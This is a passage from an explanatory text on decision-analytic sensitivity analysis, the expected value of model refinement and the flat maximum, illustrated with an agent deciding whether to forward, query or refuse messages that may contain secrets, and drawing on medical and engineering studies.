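An analyst can calculate the exact point at which the best action changes instead of trying a few values. McNamee and Celona do this for Positronics, the instrument maker bidding for a contract. They simplify its production cost to two possibilities, $200,000 and $600,000, and vary the probability of the lower one. The $500,000 bid is best as long as that probability is above about 40 percent. Below that, the company should bid $700,000, since it would probably lose money at the lower price. An even chance of each cost gives the same expected cost as the original estimate, so the company is only about ten percentage points from a different decision and has good reason to look at its costs again before it bids.

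They also vary two probabilities together and map the regions where each bid is best. A bid of $300,000 loses money on the original figures but becomes the best choice if low costs and a low rival bid are both likely. If everyone's estimates fall in the same region, they agree about what to do and can stop debating the probabilities.

The message model has two thresholds. Asking is better than forwarding when *Lp* is greater than *c*, and better than refusing when *B*(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*. Asking is therefore the best option when:

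*c*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*B*

With the original values, the lower threshold is 2/90, or about 0.022, and the upper one is 0.8. An agent that puts the chance of a secret anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3 should therefore ask the user. It could make further model calls to narrow the estimate to 0.12, but it would still ask the same question.

If the damage from a leak is 990 instead of 90, the lower threshold falls to about 0.002, and the upper threshold stays where it is. The agent's action stays the same for a message with a 10 percent chance of containing a secret. But if the chance is 1 percent, the agent should forward the message when the damage is 90 and ask when it is 990. The action changes at a damage of 200, so the designer only has to decide whether a leak would be worse than that. The lower threshold depends on the ratio of *c* to *L*, so a designer who is unsure how to score either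 of them can instead ask, for example, how many unnecessary interruptions would be as bad as one leak.

An estimate needs to be more precise the closer it is to a threshold. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the term "admissible deviation" for how far an input can move in each direction before the top answer changes. In the message model, an estimate of 0.1 could fall by 0.078 or rise by 0.7, while an estimate of 0.03 could fall by only 0.008.

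Van der Gaag and Renooij tested the idea on a network of 42 variables and 932 probabilities that estimates how far a patient's cancer of the oesophagus has advanced. One of the probabilities, a scan's false-alarm rate, was set at 0.02. For one patient, small changes in this rate greatly changed the probability of one stage, but the most likely stage stayed the same until the rate reached 0.17. For another patient, lowering a different false-alarm rate from 0.05 by just 0.002 changed the most likely stage, which could have led to a different treatment.

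The inputs that mattered also varied from patient to patient. Before the researchers entered any patient's results, 206 of the 932 probabilities influenced the answer. With results entered, as many as 826 did. A scaffold designer who runs one sensitivity analysis on a typical message could therefore discard an input that would be decisive for an unusual message.

A decision can move closer to or further from its threshold even when the uncertain inputs stay the same. Straub and colleagues also studied a proposed flood basin on the Danube, which would cost about €42 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million of damage. With future benefits discounted by 2 percent a year, better information about indirect flood damage could have reversed the decision to build. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the basin's expected advantage rose from about €7 million to almost €28 million, and none of the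 uncertain inputs was at all likely to reverse the decision. The inputs mattered most at around 2.5 percent, where the basin just broke even. Each input's share of the variance in the prediction stayed the same at every discount rate, so an analyst who looked only at those shares would have missed the change in how much the inputs mattered to the decision.

*Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) points out that thresholds show whether the action might change, but not how much that would matter. If the true chance of a secret is 0.021 and the agent estimates 0.023, it will ask when it should have forwarded the message. The mistake loses only about 0.1 on a scale where a harmless message is worth 10. Felli and Hazen prefer a measure based on the value of information, which accounts for both the likelihood of a change and the gain from it.

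The two kinds of measure can rank inputs differently. Straub and colleagues illustrate this with an invented choice between three systems for protecting against a hazard such as a flood. Learning the typical load on the system would change the choice slightly more often than learning the strength of the cheapest system (37 percent of the time against 36 percent). But learning the strength would be worth more on average (€459,000 against €336,000).

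### How much detail is enough?

McNamee and Celona advise anyone tempted to complicate a working model to ask whether a more elaborate formula would change the values much, whether more uncertainties or finer divisions would change the spread of possible results much, and whether the extra detail would add any insight. They also warn against drifting from "a model adequate to make a choice" to a "good model of reality".

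The Positronics example supports their advice. The original tree allows three possible production costs, so a graph of the possible profits has steps. When McNamee and Celona divide the costs much more finely, the steps become smooth curves, but the expected profits are still $65,000 for the $500,000 bid and $45,000 for the $700,000 bid. The finer model describes the possible profits better but leads to the same bid.

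Their first two questions are broader than necessary if the only aim is to choose an action. A detail can change the values greatly without affecting the choice, as the rate of uplift did in Switzerland. The broader questions make sense for a company president, who may need to know how much money is at risk even after settling on a bid. An agent deciding whether to forward a message has less use for that information, so its designer can simply ask whether the detail would ever change what the agent does.

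A tree with seven uncertainties, each with three branches, has 2,187 paths. McNamee and Celona find that 50 to 200 paths for each option are enough for most problems, and that about 20 usually prove sufficient once the analysis is complete. They seldom see any benefit from giving an uncertainty more than three branches. These rules of thumb come from business consulting, where a few uncertainties usually dominate. Some models, such as the cancer network, are sensitive to many more inputs.

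### What varying the inputs can miss

The results are reliable only if the ranges are accurate. McNamee and Celona note that people generally overestimate how well they know things, so their ranges tend to be too narrow. If a designer takes 0.05 to 0.3 as the range for *p* when it should be 0.005 to 0.3, they will wrongly conclude from the test that asking is always best.

As the troubled launch in Phillips's case showed, sensitivity analysis also can't test something that isn't in the model. Suppose 10 messages in every 100 contain a secret, and the model ignores the sender. The agent uses a probability of 0.1 for every message, and the thresholds suggest that this estimate needs no refining. Now suppose that 15 of the 100 messages come from automated senders such as banks, and that nine of those 15 contain a secret. The chance of a secret is then 0.6 for an automated message and about 0.012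 for any other. The agent should still ask about the automated messages, but it should forward the other 85 without asking.

Varying *p* from 0.05 to 0.3 would not have revealed this, because that range covers uncertainty about the average message, whereas adding the sender splits the messages into groups on opposite sides of the threshold. Before accepting an estimate, a designer should therefore check whether any easily available fact would split the cases this way.

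In 2000, the operations researcher Stein Wallace raised a different objection, that varying the inputs of a deterministic model can miss flexible options altogether. Analysts often start with such a model, which treats every input as known, and then change the inputs to see how the best decision changes. Flexibility requires giving something up and helps only when the decision-maker doesn't know what will happen, so it has no value in a deterministic model, whatever inputs the analyst tries.

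Asking the user is an option of this kind. If the agent is certain that the message is harmless, forwarding is worth 10 and asking 8, so it should forward. If it is certain that the message contains a secret, refusing is worth 0 and asking −2, so it should refuse. But when the chance of a secret is 0.1, asking is worth 7 and the other two options are each worth 0, so it should ask. An analyst who tested only the two certain cases would miss this and might drop asking from the model.

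McNamee and Celona's procedure avoids part of this problem. They use the deterministic stage mainly to decide which uncertainties to keep, and compare the options later with probabilities included. But they also recommend using a preliminary evaluation to eliminate inferior options when a tree is too large. If that evaluation treats the inputs as known, the analyst could eliminate the flexible option before testing it fairly.

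A safety scaffold can have the same fault without any explicit calculation. Suppose a prompt tells the agent to classify each message as safe or unsafe, then forward the safe ones and refuse the rest. Even if the designer improved the classifier, the agent would never ask the user. To make asking possible, the scaffold needs at least a third category for messages the agent is unsure about.

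## The expected value of refining a model

The expected value of refinement (EVR) is the average gain in the value of the agent's chosen action from refining the model first, not counting the effort that refinement takes. Unlike a threshold, it accounts for how likely a detail is to change the agent's action and how much better the new action would be.

Poh and Horvitz introduced the measure in the paper with the party example. They wanted to compare very different kinds of work on one scale, so that an analyst, or a program that builds its own models, could tell whether to improve a probability, split a category, add an option, or stop and act.

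### Analysis as a purchase

By 1968, decision analysts could already calculate the value of a market survey or a geological test. That year, James Matheson of Stanford Research Institute applied the same reasoning to analysis itself. Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, credits him with the idea that the purpose of analysis is to provide data that improve someone's knowledge about the main decision. On this view, an hour spent questioning an expert about a probability is an experiment, and it has no value to the decision unless its result could change the choice.

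Rex Brown, of the consulting firm Decisions and Designs, worked with the Cambridge mathematician S. R. Watson on how to put a dollar value on a proposed analysis. Brown (1978), in *Research on Decision-Analytic Technology*, describes two methods. The more ambitious one assumes that the options have a correct ranking, which a person would reach with unlimited and faultless analysis. The value of an analysis is then how much it should reduce the expected loss from falling short of that ideal. The other method compares the decision-maker's expected utility with and without the analysis. It requires fewer judgements, though Brown concedes they may be harder to obtain. Neither method counts indirect benefits, such as helping a divided board to agree.

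Nickerson and Boyd (1980), in *The Use and Value of Models in Decision Analysis*, also treat a model as a source of information. They show that, under certain conditions, modelling is worth most when all the options look equally good beforehand. Even a small discovery can then separate the options, whereas a model is unlikely to change the choice when one option is far ahead.

Poh and Horvitz extended this work with a separate version of the calculation for each kind of refinement, and used the results to decide what to refine next.

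### How the calculation works

Suppose a person has several options and could refine the model before choosing. Let μ₁ be the expected utility that option 1 will have in the refined model, μ₂ that of option 2, and so on. Nobody knows these values in advance, but the person may be able to say how likely the different possibilities are. Poh and Horvitz define:

EVR = E[max(μ₁, μ₂, …)] − max(E[μ₁], E[μ₂], …)

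E is the average over everything the refinement might reveal. The left-hand term is the value of refining the model and then taking whichever option looks best. The right-hand term is the value of choosing now. The difference can't be negative, because someone who refines the model can still take the option they would have chosen now. It is zero if that option stays best whatever the refinement reveals.

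Every kind of refinement uses the same formula but needs a different forecast. For a quantitative refinement, the party host has to forecast what a better estimate of the chance of rain, or of the host's own preferences, might be. For a conceptual one, such as splitting rain into drizzle and downpour, the host has to forecast how good each party might be in each kind of rain. For a structural one, such as adding wind speed, the host has to forecast how windy it might be and how the chance of rain might differ between windy and calm days.

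### The party example, recalculated

An outdoor party has a utility of 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, while an indoor party has 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. If π is the probability of rain, the expected utilities are:

- Outdoors: 1 − π
- Indoors: 0.67π + 0.57(1 − π) = 0.57 + 0.10π

The two are equal when π is 0.43/1.10, or about 0.391. The host's current estimate is 0.4, so the indoor party is narrowly better, by 0.61 to 0.60.

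The host expects that further study would move the estimate to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely. The new estimate would fall below 0.391 about 45.5 percent of the time, and the host would then move the party outdoors. At an estimate of 0.3, the outdoor party has a value of 0.70 and the indoor party 0.60, so moving would gain 0.10. That gain would shrink steadily to zero at 0.391, so it averages 0.05 when the host moves the party. The rest of the time the host would stay indoors and gain nothing. The EVR is therefore 0.455 × 0.05, or about 0.0227.

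Poh and Horvitz print 0.0224 because they round the threshold to 0.38. Their other three results contain larger errors.

| Refinement | Best choice before refining | Printed EVR | Correct EVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better estimate of the chance of rain | Indoors, 0.61 | 0.0224 | 0.0227 |
| Better estimates of the host's preferences | Indoors, 0.61 | 0.0273 | 0.0044 |
| Splitting rain into drizzle and downpour | Outdoors, 0.62 | 0.3008 | 0.0008 |
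| Adding a party on the porch | Outdoors, 0.62 | 0.0057 | 0.0011 |

For the preferences, each of the host's utilities for the indoor party could be off by up to 0.05 in either direction. The indoor party's expected utility could therefore be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.66, and the host would switch to the outdoor party only if it fell below the outdoor party's 0.60. That happens a third of the time, with an average gain of about 0.013. The printed calculation uses probabilities that add up to 1.04.

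The printed value for splitting rain is impossible. With the stated figures, neither party can have an expected utility above 0.63 after the split, so refining can't gain more than 0.01 over the 0.62 the host already expects. Poh and Horvitz subtract 0.62 from 0.9208, which is probably a typo for 0.6208. For the porch, they let the expected utility range from 0.564 to 0.664, but the stated inputs give a range of only 0.594 to 0.634.

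The corrections change the ranking. In the printed results, splitting rain is worth more than ten times as much as the next-best option, refining the preferences. In the corrected results, the host should work on the chance of rain first, and splitting rain ranks last.

Even the corrected ranking can mislead, because the four calculations don't start from the same choice. Before considering drizzle, the host planned an indoor party. Recognising drizzle as a separate case changes the plan to an outdoor party and raises the expected utility from 0.61 to 0.62. The EVR of 0.0008 covers only the next step, determining the new utilities. Measured from the original indoor plan, the full drizzle refinement is worth about 0.011, which ranks it second.

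The method is limited because a person has to forecast a distinction's effects to calculate its EVR. By then, the person has already thought of the distinction and may have got most of the benefit.

### Refining the message model

In the message model, where *p* is the chance of a secret, forwarding has an expected utility of 10 − 100*p*, asking the user has 8 − 10*p*, and refusing has 0. Suppose the agent thinks more work would move its estimate of *p* to somewhere between 0 and 0.04, with every value equally likely. The average is 0.02, so without more work the agent should forward the message, which is worth 8, rather than ask, which is worth 7.8.

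Asking is better when *p* exceeds 0.022, and the refined estimate would exceed that threshold 44.4 percent of the time. In those cases, the gain from asking would range from 0 to 1.6 units and average 0.8. The expected value of refining the model (EVR) is therefore 0.444 × 0.8, or about 0.36 units, on a scale where interrupting the user counts as a loss of 2 units.

Now suppose the refined estimate could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. This range is five times as wide, but asking is the best action across all of it, so the EVR is zero. An agent that always worked on its least certain estimate would choose the wrong message to think about.

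The message model also behaves as Nickerson and Boyd's result suggests. If the range keeps its width of 0.04 but is centred on the threshold, so that forwarding and asking are equally good before refinement, the EVR rises from 0.36 to 0.45. If the range runs from 0.03 to 0.07, the EVR falls to zero.

A structural refinement can be valuable even when a better estimate of the average is not. In the earlier example, 10 messages in 100 contained a secret, and nine of them were among the 15 from automated senders. If the agent doesn't know the sender, it asks about every message, which is worth 7 per message. If it does, it asks about the 15 automated messages, which is worth 2 each, and forwards the other 85, which is worth about 8.8 each. The average rises to 7.8, so adding the sender to the model has an EVR of 0.8.

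### The limit set by perfect information

The value of perfect information is the gain from learning an uncertain fact before choosing. A host who knew for certain whether it would rain would go indoors in rain and outdoors in sunshine, for an average of 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.868. That is 0.258 more than the 0.61 available now, so no study of the weather can be worth more than 0.258 to the host.

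Poh and Horvitz report that this value is an upper limit on the EVR of any structural refinement. The same limit applies to better estimates of the fact's probability. The calculation uses only numbers already in the model, so nobody has to forecast what a refinement would reveal. If a study of the weather would cost the host more than 0.258, the host can reject it without working out how good it is.

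When the chance of a secret is 0.1, an agent that knew whether each message contained one would forward the harmless messages and refuse the rest, for an average payoff of 9. Asking the user is worth 7, so perfect information is worth 2. The difference is 2 because, in this model, asking also gives the agent perfect information, but the interruption reduces the payoff by 2. An equally reliable silent check would be worth using if it reduced the payoff by less than 2.

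The same quantity appears in research on human conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to study when people ask for clarification and when they act. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. The expected regret of the action that looks best on current information equals the value of perfect information.

The value of perfect information doesn't limit the gain from adding a new option. Suppose the agent could black out anything that looks like a code before forwarding the message, and that this was worth 9.5 for a harmless message and 7 for one with a secret. The expected utility of this option would be 9.25, which is 2.25 more than asking and more than the agent could expect from perfect information with only the old options. A designer who used the value of perfect information to rule out all further work would miss this option.

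### Costs and the stopping rule

To decide whether a refinement is worth making, Poh and Horvitz subtract two costs from the EVR:

net EVR = EVR − cost of making the refinement − added cost of solving the refined model

In consulting, building a more detailed model mainly takes people's time, and analysts can usually ignore the extra computation because a computer solves the larger model quickly. A scaffold's designer may have to take the extra computation more seriously. If the scaffold puts a longer diagram in front of the language model at every step, the agent has to process the added length every time, though it doesn't have to redraw the diagram for each decision.

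In principle, an analyst should compare every possible sequence of refinements, because each one changes the value of the others. The number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable, so Poh and Horvitz propose a greedy loop:

1. Estimate the net EVR of each available refinement, as if it would be the last one before acting.
2. Make the refinement with the highest net EVR.
3. Recalculate the values for the refined model.
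4. When no refinement has a positive net EVR, stop and take the best action.

Suppose the phone agent can look up the sender, with a penalty of 0.1, or run a full check that always detects a secret, with a penalty of 1.5. The net EVR is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for the lookup and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for the full check. The agent therefore looks up the sender first, then reconsiders the full check.

| | Sender unknown | Automated sender | Any other sender |
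|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a secret | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| Best action without the full check | Ask, 7 | Ask, 2 | Forward, 8.8 |
| EVR of the full check | 2 | 2 | 1.06 |
| Net EVR of the full check | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.44 |

The agent runs the full check on automated messages and forwards the others immediately. This policy has a net value of about 7.8 per message, compared with 7.5 for running the full check on everything and 7 for always asking. The amount of detail worth modelling therefore varies between messages, even though the agent uses the same rule for all of them.

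The loop can stop too early when two refinements are useful only together. Suppose the chance of a secret is 0.1, the damage from a leak is equally likely to be 30 or 90, and the loss from an interruption is equally likely to be 2 or 4. On the average values, asking is better than forwarding by 3. If the agent learned only the damage, forwarding could at best tie with asking. If it learned only the loss from an interruption, asking would still be better by at least 2. Each refinement therefore has an EVR of zero, and the loop stops. If the agent learned both, there would be a one-in-four chance that the damage was 30 and the loss from an interruption was 4. Forwarding would then be better by 1, so the pair has an EVR of 0.25.

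Poh and Horvitz acknowledge that the assumption behind the greedy loop is usually false. They suggest looking two steps ahead when no single refinement is worthwhile. This would find the pair in the example, but ten possible refinements make 45 pairs. Calculating their values also takes time, and an agent should not give up 0.5 units of value in computing time to learn that a refinement is worth 0.3. The value of perfect information is a useful first test because it needs little calculation.

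*Dynamic Construction and Refinement of Utility-Based Categorization Models* (Poh, Fehling and Horvitz, 1999) applies the loop to a machine that decides how finely to classify what it observes. The example is an automated milling machine with sensors for sound, cutting force and electric current. At the coarsest level, the machine is either within its normal limits or outside them. It can divide "outside" into tool failure, sensor failure and a temporary state as the tool enters or leaves the metal, and then divide tool failure into a worn tool, a broken tool and chatter, a damaging vibration.

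These finer categories may be useful because they call for different actions. The machine should replace a broken tool immediately, but it can often stop chatter by cutting less deeply or more slowly. At each stage, the controller weighs the expected improvement in its action against the computing time a finer model needs. It can also merge categories it has already separated.

### Where the forecast comes from

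The main difficulty with EVR is that someone has to forecast what a refinement will reveal before making it. The first result for the message model was based on the assumption that more work could move the estimate to anywhere between 0 and 0.04. If the work could move it only to between 0.01 and 0.03, the EVR would be 0.14 instead of 0.36. If the range were only 0.018 to 0.022, the EVR would be zero. An agent that underestimates how much it has left to learn will stop refining too soon, and the calculation will not show the error.

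Rice had already met this problem. Questioning an expert about an uncertain quantity yields a whole probability distribution, so a full forecast would be a distribution over distributions, which there was no practical way to obtain. Rice showed that a much simpler forecast is enough for some problems. If the outcome's value is a quadratic function of the decisions and the uncertain quantities, and these quantities are independent, the analyst only has to estimate how far each one's mean is likely to shift. The result is exact in the quadratic case and approximate for smooth functions close to it.

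The message model allows a similar shortcut. Its expected utilities are linear in *p*, so the designer needs to forecast only what values the estimate of *p* might move to after an extra check. This is easier than forecasting everything the check might report, but the designer still needs a basis for the forecast.

Poh and Horvitz suspect that experienced analysts already have this knowledge. An analyst who has built fifty models may know roughly how much another day's work on a sales forecast usually changes it. For automated systems, they propose collecting statistics on past refinements and their results, especially where a program builds a new model for each problem. They hadn't yet tested either suggestion on real decisions.

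Consultants have struggled to collect such records. Brown and Watson tried to work out what three completed analyses had been worth, hoping this would help them value similar projects in advance. *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999* (Clemen and Kwit, 2001) uses the company's records to estimate that decision analysis contributed about a billion dollars over the decade. Clemen and Kwit say such estimates are rare because most projects happen only once, so organisations find it hard to identify and document their value. An analyst can't use Kodak's total to decide whether the next model needs another variable.

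Agents are better suited to this kind of record-keeping because they repeat similar tasks thousands of times. For each message, a designer could log the action the agent would have taken without an extra check, the action it chose after the check, the cost of the check, and whether the message contained a secret. Suppose that in 1,000 test messages the check changes the action 40 times, always from forwarding to asking, and that 10 of those 40 messages contain a secret. Each leak avoided gains 88 (the difference between −90 and −2), and each unnecessary question loses 2. The total gain is 10 × 88 − 30 × 2 = 820, or 0.82 per message, which the designer can compare with the cost of the check.

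The log has to include what was really in the messages, because the agent's own estimates can make a useless check look valuable. Suppose every message has a 2 percent chance of containing a secret, and a faulty check reports either 0 or 4 percent at random. The agent forwards the message if the check reports 0 and asks if it reports 4 percent. By the agent's revised estimates, the check gains 0.8 per message, but it actually loses 0.1 per message, because the agent asks about a random half of the messages and each question is worth 0.2 less than forwarding.

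In ordinary use, nobody may ever find out that a forwarded message did harm, so simulated messages with known contents are a better source of data. Even with simulated messages, the estimates are unstable when harms are rare. If the 40 messages had happened to include five secrets instead of 10, the estimated gain would have been 0.37 instead of 0.82. The designer also needs to run the check on a random sample of messages, including some for which the stopping rule would skip it as not worthwhile. Otherwise the log will contain no evidence about those messages, and the designer can't find out if the rule is wrong.

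### Letting a language model make the forecast

Recent research on clarifying questions uses the language model itself to make the forecast. Dong and colleagues' method follows the same greedy loop as Poh and Horvitz's, with questions as the refinements. The agent proposes a few questions, imagines replies to them, and re-estimates what the user wants after each reply. It asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, then updates its beliefs when the user answers. It repeats this until no question is worth asking or it reaches a set limit.

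Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or stopped at a set level of confidence. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed guessing an animal, where a correct answer was worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold stops at the same level of confidence in both tasks, while one that calculates the value of a question asks more when the stakes are higher.

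Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that acting can also produce information, because a user may correct the agent afterwards. Their method, REVOIR, keeps a small set of weighted guesses about what the user wants. It simulates the user's answer to a question and the user's correction of an action, then compares the two after subtracting the burden of each. When corrections are easy, it often acts first. Acting first is reasonable when the user can reject the answer, but a correction doesn't help once the phone agent has sent a live login code to a stranger. A safety scaffold should count the value of later corrections only when the agent can undo the action.

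In tests on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked. Another language model simulated the users, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the test fairer by withholding the simulator's own model of the user from REVOIR.

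These results show that a language model can forecast answers well enough for the greedy rule to be useful, at least on tasks such as shopping and housework, but not that it can forecast rare harms. An agent that has never considered that a message might contain a login code won't imagine a reply that mentions one, so it will calculate that asking is worthless. The designer could find this error by using logs to compare the value the agent predicted for its questions with the value they turned out to have.

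The calculation also takes effort. An agent that considers five questions with three possible replies each has to revise its beliefs 15 times before it asks anything. This may be worthwhile before a bank transfer, but not before sharing a recipe.

### Deciding when to think longer

An agent can also refine its view of a message by reasoning about it for longer. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces the idea of valuing a computation by its effect on later decisions to 1991 work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, which other researchers have since applied to language models. *MetaCtrl* (2026) states the rule in the same terms as net EVR: more reasoning is worthwhile only while its net expected benefit is positive. Reasoning past that point is overthinking, and stopping earlier is underthinking.

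Language models don't reliably follow this rule without help. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) finds that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions. One difficulty, according to *MetaCtrl*, is that it's hard to predict from the question alone how much reasoning a particular model will need. A controller therefore has to keep reassessing the value of further reasoning as the model works, much as the greedy loop recalculates after each refinement.

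*When2Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between answering directly and reasoning first, and to vary how long it reasons. It warns that reducing computation can lower accuracy on hard cases. If the designer of a safety scaffold judges such a method by average accuracy, they might not notice that the agent now reasons too little about a few unusual messages that could do serious damage.

Separating the decision about which further work is worth doing from the work itself seems to help. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) makes this decision explicitly. Across four benchmarks and three leading models, it outperformed the alternative in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. Its judgements of the quality of its work were also more reliable than the confidence reported by the parts of the system that did the work. The benchmarks measured task performance, so they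 don't show whether such an agent would also be better at recognising dangerous actions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked users for clarification less often as reasoning effort increased, and were worse than REVOIR at judging whether a question would help. A designer who raises the reasoning effort to make a phone agent more careful should therefore check that it still asks when it should. The user may know something the agent can't work out by thinking, such as whether the message's unfamiliar recipient is the user's accountant.

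## Why rough numbers often suffice, and when they do not

The lower threshold in the message model, about 0.022, depends on guesses about how bad a leak or an interruption would be, so it is less exact than it looks. Such guesses often do little harm, partly because expected value has a flat maximum, meaning it changes so slowly near the best choice that a moderate error loses very little.

### The flat maximum

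Researchers had come across this effect perhaps a dozen times, usually to their dismay, before v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) treated it in fairly general terms in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. They were concerned about experiments that pay volunteers for accurate answers, because the money gives volunteers little reason to take care if a careless answer earns almost as much as a careful one.

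In one example, a volunteer states the probability *r* that she has seen something before. Under a common payment rule, she receives 1 − (1 − r)² if she has seen it and 1 − r² if she hasn't. Suppose she thinks the probability is 0.7. Stating 0.7 earns her 0.79 on average, stating 0.6 earns 0.78, and stating 0.5 earns 0.75. An error of 0.1 therefore lowers her average payment by 0.01, and an error twice as large lowers it by four times as much. Any smooth curve behaves roughly this way near its highest point, because it is level there and falls slowly at first.

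The same pattern appears when a person applies a slightly wrong rule to many decisions. Suppose a volunteer has to say which of two objects is brighter, and earns one cent if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. She should choose the first object whenever she thinks it has more than a 50 percent chance of being the brighter one. If she uses some other cutoff *p*, and all probabilities are equally likely to come up, her average loss is:

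loss = ½U(p − p*)²

Here *p\** is the best cutoff, and *U* is how much more a right answer earns than a wrong one, summed over the two cases, which is two cents. A cutoff of 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5 loses about 8 percent of the best possible earnings. Even a volunteer who picked a new cutoff at random every time would lose only about 11 percent.

The error is squared because, as the cutoff moves away from the best one, the volunteer chooses the worse answer more often and loses more on average each time she does. But the percentages depend on the payments. If a wrong answer cost her a cent instead of earning nothing, a cutoff of 0.25 would lose 25 percent of her best possible earnings.

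The formula also applies when the agent chooses between forwarding a message and asking the user. Suppose the probability that a message contains a secret is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 across messages, and the agent estimates it correctly but sets its threshold for asking too high.

| How far the cutoff is too high | Average loss per message if a leak does damage of 90 | Average loss per message if a leak does damage of 990 |
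|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.98 |

The losses in the middle column are all small compared with the value of forwarding a harmless message, which is 10. The designer could set the cutoff at 0.03 instead of 0.022 and lose little. In the right-hand column, the damage is 11 times as large, so the losses are too. As von Winterfeldt and Edwards point out, a loss of 1 percent is still a lot of money if the decision is big enough.

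They add that a poor cutoff does the most harm in tasks of moderate difficulty. It matters less in very easy tasks, because few cases fall between the right cutoff and the wrong one, and in very hard tasks, because the person is so unsure that both answers have nearly the same expected value.

If several models perform about equally well, a developer can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that the flat maximum can be an advantage for this reason, although modellers have complained that it makes competing models hard to tell apart by their results.

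### Adding noise to medical diagnoses

The flat maximum concerns errors in a final estimate or cutoff. A larger model contains hundreds of probabilities, and errors in them might add up or cancel out. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues investigated this by adding errors to the probabilities in models of liver and bile disease (*Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, 2013, first published in 1996).

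The models were belief networks, which resemble influence diagrams but contain only uncertain events. They used three kinds of probability:

- A link is the chance that a disease produces a particular finding, such as abdominal pain.
- A leak is the chance that the finding appears without any of the causes in the model.
- A prior is the chance that a patient has the disease before anyone looks at the findings.

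Henrion and colleagues took three networks from a larger medical knowledge base. The networks covered two, three and four diseases and had 42, 146 and 245 nodes respectively. The researchers had too few real patients for a reliable test, so they generated artificial ones from the full knowledge base. They revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from complaints a patient would volunteer to the results of invasive tests such as biopsies. At the first stage, the three-disease network gave the true diagnosis an average probability of only 0.22. By the last stage, the average across all three networks was 0.978.

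The researchers added noise by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds by a random factor, and converting the result back. At the lowest of the three noise levels, this typically multiplied or divided the odds by about ten, so a probability of 0.8 (odds of four to one) could easily become 0.98 or 0.29. At the highest level, the typical factor was a thousand, which pushed most probabilities close to zero or one.

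The researchers added noise to the links, leaks and priors separately and made ten random versions of each combination. Including the three original networks, they tested 273 networks in 291,200 runs. More noise consistently made the diagnoses worse, but surprisingly little on average for such large errors. Noise in the links did the most damage. One explanation for the small average effect is that the correct probability was often close to zero or one, where noise has little effect. Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and connections is much more important than measuring the connections precisely.

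The average combined two very different results, though. Without added noise, the networks gave an average probability of 0.97 to the absence of a disease that was absent, but only 0.73 to the presence of one that was present. Noise in the links significantly lowered the second figure, making the networks worse at recognising diseases that patients had, but had no detectable effect on the first. Noise in the leaks mostly had the opposite effect and led to more false alarms.

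Noisy links weaken the evidence that a finding provides for a disease. Suppose a disease causes a finding half the time (a link of 0.5), and the finding appears for other reasons in 1 percent of patients. Seeing the finding should multiply the odds of the disease by about 50. If noise changes the link to 0.9, the finding multiplies the odds by 90, and if noise changes it to 0.1, by only 11. The two errors are equally large in terms of odds, but the first less than doubles the multiplier while the second cuts it to less than a quarter. When the finding is absent, noisy links make its absence count too strongly against the disease.

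A safety scaffold that combined clues about secrets in the same way could have the same fault. Suppose 95 of every 100 messages are harmless and the scaffold starts with the two averages from the medical networks, which gives it an overall score of 0.958. If the average probability it gives to real secrets falls from 0.73 to 0.53, the overall score falls only to 0.948. Henrion and colleagues deliberately gave most of their artificial patients at least one disease, so missed diseases affected their average more than they would in ordinary use. A designer should report results for dangerous and harmless messages separately.

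### Errors that an average score misses

Henrion and colleagues scored each network by the average probability it gave to the truth, but this score can't detect some serious errors. In their example, each patient in a group has a 70 percent chance of having a disease. System A always gives the disease a probability of 0.7, so its score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, although the paper prints 0.56. System B is very noisy and gives 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Its average is also 0.7, so it gets the same score.

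Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose predicted probability of illness is above 0.5. With system A, the doctor treats everyone. With system B, the doctor sends half the patients home, and 70 percent of those are ill. The table adds a third system, which always outputs 1.0, and a second score, which uses the same formula as the volunteer's payment rule.

| System | Average probability given to the truth | Score under the payment rule | Ill patients left untreated, per 100 patients |
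|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0 |
| B: 1.0 or 0.4 at random | 0.58 | 0.70 | 35 |
| C: always 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The first score ranks system C highest, even though C is wrong to be certain. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their score isn't "proper", so a system can sometimes do better by giving a probability other than its true estimate. The payment rule is proper and ranks system A highest, but it can't separate B from C, even though only B leaves ill patients untreated. To find that difference, someone has to apply the threshold and count the mistakes.

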